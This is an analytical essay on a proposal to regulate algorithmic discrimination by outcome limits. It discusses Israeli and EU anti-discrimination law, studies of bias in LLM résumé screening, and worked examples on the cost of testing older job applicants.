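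Neither experiment followed applicants into a job, so neither can directly show whether the models' preferences were accurate. But an accurate generalisation is unlikely, because the direction of the racial bias differed between the two experiments, and in the second it depended on details of the prompt unrelated to how well either group works. An inherited stereotype could explain the lower scores for Black men, but it explains a general preference for women poorly, since human employers have often preferred men. The developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid prejudice, which would be a case of the developer bias that Kricheli-Katz and Matalon warn about. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments, so the size and direction of the biases may have changed.

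The second experiment supports the article's points about proxies and tracing. The models could infer an applicant's race from the college on the résumé and became biased, but this bias was not visible in their written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found a remedy that goes further than deleting a trait from the data. They identified the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex and neutralised them, which kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5%. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce a bias without knowing which word on a résumé caused it.

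### Her other work in this area

Kricheli-Katz had already surveyed such remedies with Ronen Avraham. *Battling Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Kricheli-Katz and Avraham, 2023) collects legal, social, economic and technical solutions from the academic literature and groups them by the stage of the process at which they apply. The report was still in progress when they announced it. The article with Matalon cites an unpublished copy, among other points on the difficulty of tracing a discriminatory result.

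Her 2025 paper with Avraham, on identifying who wrote unsigned US Supreme Court opinions, raises a problem similar to that of proxies, although it isn't about discrimination. Taking a judge's name off an opinion does not remove everything that could reveal who wrote it.

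## Her proposal to judge algorithms by their results

Kricheli-Katz and Matalon propose separate discrimination rules for people and algorithms. When a person makes a decision, courts would still ask whether it was discriminatory. When an algorithm makes it, the test would instead be how the results affect different groups. If the gap between groups was too large, somebody would have to recalibrate the algorithm, which means adjusting its results after the fact. Existing law would still apply to programmers' own discriminatory choices.

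The proposal follows from the claim that even an accurate algorithm discriminates statistically. If that is right, there is little point in asking whether a particular algorithm discriminates, because nearly all of them do, and it is more useful to ask how much inequality to accept.

### Why current Israeli law falls short

Israel bans discrimination in the two areas where algorithms matter most. The *Employment (Equal Opportunities) Law 5748-1988* covers hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, and a law from 2000 covers goods, services and entry to public places. Both list protected traits, such as sex, age, religion and nationality, but allow different treatment when the nature of the job or service requires it.

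The courts read that exception narrowly. In the El Al ruling on the early retirement of cabin crew, known in Israel as *Rekant*, the Supreme Court treated the need for an age limit as an objective question, so the employer's opinion does not settle it and customers' stereotypes do not count. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency quoted the court's president, Aharon Barak, as writing that a flight "is not a beauty contest". In 2004 the court also struck down maximum recruitment ages of 35 and 40. The employers argued that the work was demanding but produced no evidence that this justified the limits.

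Kricheli-Katz and Matalon find the same reluctance to rely on group averages in a case about damages. A road accident injured a five-month-old Bedouin girl, Rim Abu Hanna, and the court had to estimate what she would have earned as an adult. The insurance company objected to an award of 500,000 shekels because most women from her community did not have paid jobs. In *Migdal Insurance Company v. Abu-Hana* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume an injured child would have earned the national average wage, whatever her sex, religion or ethnicity. The insurer's statistic may have been accurate, but Justice Eliezer Rivlin objected that using it would endorse the existing division of resources. Dorfman and Barak argue in *Whose Loss is it?* (2022) that the same reasoning should protect people with disabilities and some adults on low incomes. Barak wrote the main opinion in the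 El Al case.

Insurance is the main exception, because insurers may set prices by statistical risk even when a protected group pays more as a result. Older people, for example, pay more for long-term care cover. However, the EU no longer lets insurers charge women and men different prices, and the United States forbids prices based on race, even though life expectancy differs between racial groups. Israel also still has a general retirement age. In *Labor Appeal (National) 35753-03-24 Rosa Rochelmer* (2025), the National Labour Court repeated that this rule is in tension with the ban on age discrimination and that employers must consider letting people stay on. The law therefore already allows some accurate generalisations and forbids others, depending on the market.

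A human employer can obey the ban by ignoring applicants' ages and testing their fitness. An algorithm without data on age can still infer it from proxies. A rejected applicant may never learn that a program filtered out her CV, let alone why. If courts applied the ban strictly, it could cover almost any algorithm that sorts applicants for jobs in which groups differ on average, but hardly anyone could enforce it in practice.

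Adding traits to the list helps only a little, because lawmakers can't list every possible proxy. The employment law now protects place of residence too, for example, so an employer whose program marks applicants down for their postcode may be breaking the law whether or not race or religion is involved.

### The cost of testing older applicants

The article's main example is an employer who uses an algorithm to fill physically demanding jobs. The algorithm sends her only young applicants because they are more likely to be fit for the work. Some older applicants would be suitable, but finding them costs more than the algorithm's designers think it is worth.

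Kricheli-Katz and Matalon give no numbers, so the following ones are only illustrative. Suppose that 60% of younger applicants and 20% of older applicants would pass a fitness test. An employer who tests 100 younger people finds 60 who are suitable. If she tests 80 younger and 20 older people instead, she finds 48 and 4, or 52 in all. To find 60 with the same mix, she needs about 116 tests, and the extra 16 are the screening cost. More generally, if *s* is the share of older people among those she tests:

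tests needed = 60 ÷ (0.6 − 0.4 × *s*)

| Older share of people tested | Tests needed to find 60 | Extra tests | Suitable older people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 108 | 8 | about 2 |
| 20% | 116 | 16 | about 5 |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 15 |

The employer needs five tests on average to find one suitable older person, but fewer than two to find a suitable younger one. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon stress that the law would require her to pay for the search, but not to hire anyone who fails the test.

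The existing ban on age discrimination may already require more than a modest limit on the gap would. If equal numbers of older and younger people apply and the employer ignores age completely, half of those she tests will be older, and she will need 150 tests. A rule requiring only a fifth to be older would cost her less than obeying the ban. The proposal would therefore help older applicants only if employers now evade the ban or if lawmakers set the required share high enough.

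### What lawmakers would have to decide

Kricheli-Katz and Matalon do not say how large a gap the law should allow. They consider requiring the people an algorithm selects to mirror the whole population, but note that this would be very expensive for some jobs and cheap for others. They would rather take account of who applied, what the work involves and how much screening costs.

The answer may also depend on the market and the trait. People might accept a gap between women and men in life insurance premiums but not in hiring, or the reverse. They might tolerate a gap between age groups that they would reject between the sexes.

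Combinations of traits make the choice harder, because an algorithm can satisfy a separate rule for each trait and still exclude everyone who has both. Suppose the employer's 116 tests must include 23 older people and equal numbers of women and men. The algorithm could choose 23 older men, 35 younger men and 58 younger women. This would meet both rules, but no older woman would get a test. A rule for older women specifically would prevent this, but it would further reduce the number of people who pass if older women were less likely to pass than the people they replaced.

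Someone must also pay for the extra tests. If each test costs 500 shekels, the 16 extra tests cost 8,000 shekels, or about 130 for each person hired. If employers pay, the cost is highest for employers whose jobs require something that differs between groups, such as physical strength. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon therefore ask whether the public should bear some of the cost. They also leave open who would supervise the results and what expertise the supervisors would need.

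They say less about which results to measure. A perfect algorithm that picked out exactly the suitable people among 100 younger and 100 older applicants might select 60 of the younger and 20 of the older. It would make no mistakes about either group but leave a gap of 40 percentage points between their selection rates. A supervisor who counted errors would approve it, but one who compared selection rates might not. Real algorithms do make errors, and von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) explains in *Discriminatory AI and the Law* that designers cannot give two groups the same rates for every kind of error when the groups' underlying risks differ. Employers would therefore need to know which results to measure before they could follow the proposal.

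### Whether existing law already examines results

Discrimination law may already do much of what Kricheli-Katz and Matalon propose. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, it covers decisions made by people, by machines, and by people who accept a machine's suggestion. In the EU, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court therefore looks at the rule's effects before it considers the reasons for it. This objection is an inference from von Ungern-Sternberg's chapter, which was written before the Israeli article appeared.

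Israeli law has similar tools. In the El Al case, the Supreme Court accepted that a worker can prove discrimination by showing its result in practice, even if no rule mentions age. The employer must then show that the job requires the difference. The 1988 law also treats irrelevant job conditions as discrimination. In a 1990 case about women's earlier retirement, the Supreme Court pointed out that English courts do not require proof of intent to discriminate. An algorithm's lack of intentions therefore need not rule out a finding of discrimination.

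Von Ungern-Sternberg sets out a three-step test of whether a rule is justified, which also works for the hiring example:

1. *Does the rule serve its aim?* Testing only younger applicants does help the employer find suitable people.
2. *Would a less harmful rule work equally well at no greater cost?* Including older applicants takes 16 more tests, so it is not equally cheap.
3. *Do the benefits outweigh the harm?* The court must weigh the cost of 16 tests against the lost chances of older applicants.

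This last question is almost the one that Kricheli-Katz and Matalon want lawmakers to answer, but a court answers it after the fact, for one employer, and only if somebody sues.

European claimants have won such cases. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) describe how a bank refused a Finnish man credit for online purchases. The bank used a program to score applicants by sex, age, first language and place of residence, without asking about their income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice and said the bank had to assess applicants individually. In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders through a rating system that made no allowance for absence due to illness, childcare or strikes.

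However, both systems were unusually easy to understand, because the bank used protected traits openly and Deliveroo's ratings depended on whether riders turned up. Mezei and Träger argue in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU* that claimants usually cannot obtain the training data or find out how a model works, so their rights remain largely theoretical. A company can also defend unequal results by arguing that its predictions are accurate.

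That defence matters most here, because Kricheli-Katz and Matalon worry about accurate predictions in particular. Sargeant and Magnusson, who write mainly about British law, find that unequal results carry little legal weight if they reflect legitimate differences between groups. British courts also resist fixed statistical thresholds. A limit set in advance would be a real change, because a company would have to reduce any gap above it even if its predictions were correct.

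The objection therefore weakens the case for a separate body of law but not the case for limits. Lawmakers could keep the existing ban and add a maximum gap and a duty to report results. Israel could build on its 1988 law, which already lets labour inspectors demand information from employers.

Sargeant and Magnusson also warn that forcing equal results can harm the group the law means to protect when the difference between groups is real. A lender, for example, might have to give loans to people who cannot repay them. The danger is small in the article's hiring example, because everyone still has to pass the fitness test. It is greater in lending, where the lender learns whether the prediction was right only after making the loan. The proposal is therefore easier to defend for deciding whom to test or interview than for making final decisions.

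### Current rules in the EU

The EU's directives against discrimination cover traits such as race, sex, age and disability, but not all in the same areas of life. Its data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It makes exceptions where the person consents, a contract requires the decision or a statute authorises it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that credit scoring can fall under these rules.

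The EU's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems, including programs that screen job applicants, to check training data and keep technical records. This could give claimants some of the evidence they now lack. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Israel had no comparable statute when Kricheli-Katz and Matalon published their article.

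### What an individual applicant could lose

None of these authors discusses what would happen to an older applicant if an algorithm rejected her but its overall results stayed within the permitted gap. Under the El Al ruling, she can argue that the employer had to assess her individually. If discrimination law no longer covered algorithmic decisions, she might have no claim at all. In the hiring example, suppose 100 older people apply and 20 of them are suitable. An employer who tests 23 older applicants will find about 5 of those 20, and the other 15 will lose their chance because of their age. The employer could lawfully do this with an algorithm, although the law forbids her to do it herself.

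Kricheli-Katz and Matalon could reply that a right is of little use to an applicant who can't find out why the algorithm rejected her. That is a good reason to add a check on results, but not to abolish the individual claim, because some applicants will be able to prove their case, as the Finnish man did.

### Decisions that people and algorithms share

Setting different legal rules for people and algorithms also causes problems when the two make a decision together. None of these authors raises this objection either. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon mention in a footnote that when an algorithm only makes a recommendation, the final decision is the person's. An employer could therefore avoid the limits on results by having an employee approve whatever the program suggests. Even the Omer Berger case would be hard to classify, because an officer made the final choice.

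The decision in the hiring example is also shared, since the algorithm picks the applicants and the employer tests and hires them. The process is best divided into stages. No person considers the applicants whom the algorithm leaves out, so their rejection is fully automated and the limits on results can apply to it. Ordinary discrimination law can apply to how the employer treats the rest. The SCHUFA judgment supports this approach, because the court applied the rules on automated decisions to the agency's score even though a bank had refused the loan.

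This works less well for a program that ranks applicants without rejecting any. A recruiter who receives a ranked list of 200 names may read only the first 20, so the program largely determines who has a chance, even though the recruiter is free to read on. Von Ungern-Sternberg's approach avoids this problem because it applies the same rules however the person and the program divide the work.

### Changing the results before the algorithm decides

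Kricheli-Katz and Matalon conclude that people can probably reduce accurate statistical discrimination only after they see the results. Developers have other options, and the article itself describes ways of correcting data before training. Sargeant and Magnusson cite research on models with fairness limits built in. In a simple version, the training program minimises two things at once:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

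If λ is zero, the program optimizes only for accuracy. As λ rises, it gives more weight to reducing the gap, even if that means more errors. Developers can also compare models that predict about equally well and choose the one with the smallest gap, which may sacrifice almost no accuracy.

These methods undermine the claim that correction must come afterwards. They still require the choice that the article leaves to lawmakers, because somebody has to set λ or the permitted gap.

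Better information about individuals can reduce both the gap and the cost. Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests that car insurers could set prices by how people drive rather than by their age or sex. In the hiring example, a program that knew exactly who was fit would need only 60 tests to find 60 suitable people. If equal numbers of older and younger people had applied and the program chose at random among those who were fit, about 15 of the 60 would be older. The employer would find the same number of older people with 150 tests if she ignored age, but the program would require much more data about applicants' health.

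Recalibration afterwards also faces a legal obstacle. The simplest method is to give one group a lower cut-off score, which treats people differently because of a protected trait. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, British law counts a policy that directly favours one racial group as discrimination against everyone else, and good motives are no defence. In a country with such a rule, lawmakers would have to authorise this method before anyone could use it. That is an argument for giving algorithms at least some rules of their own.
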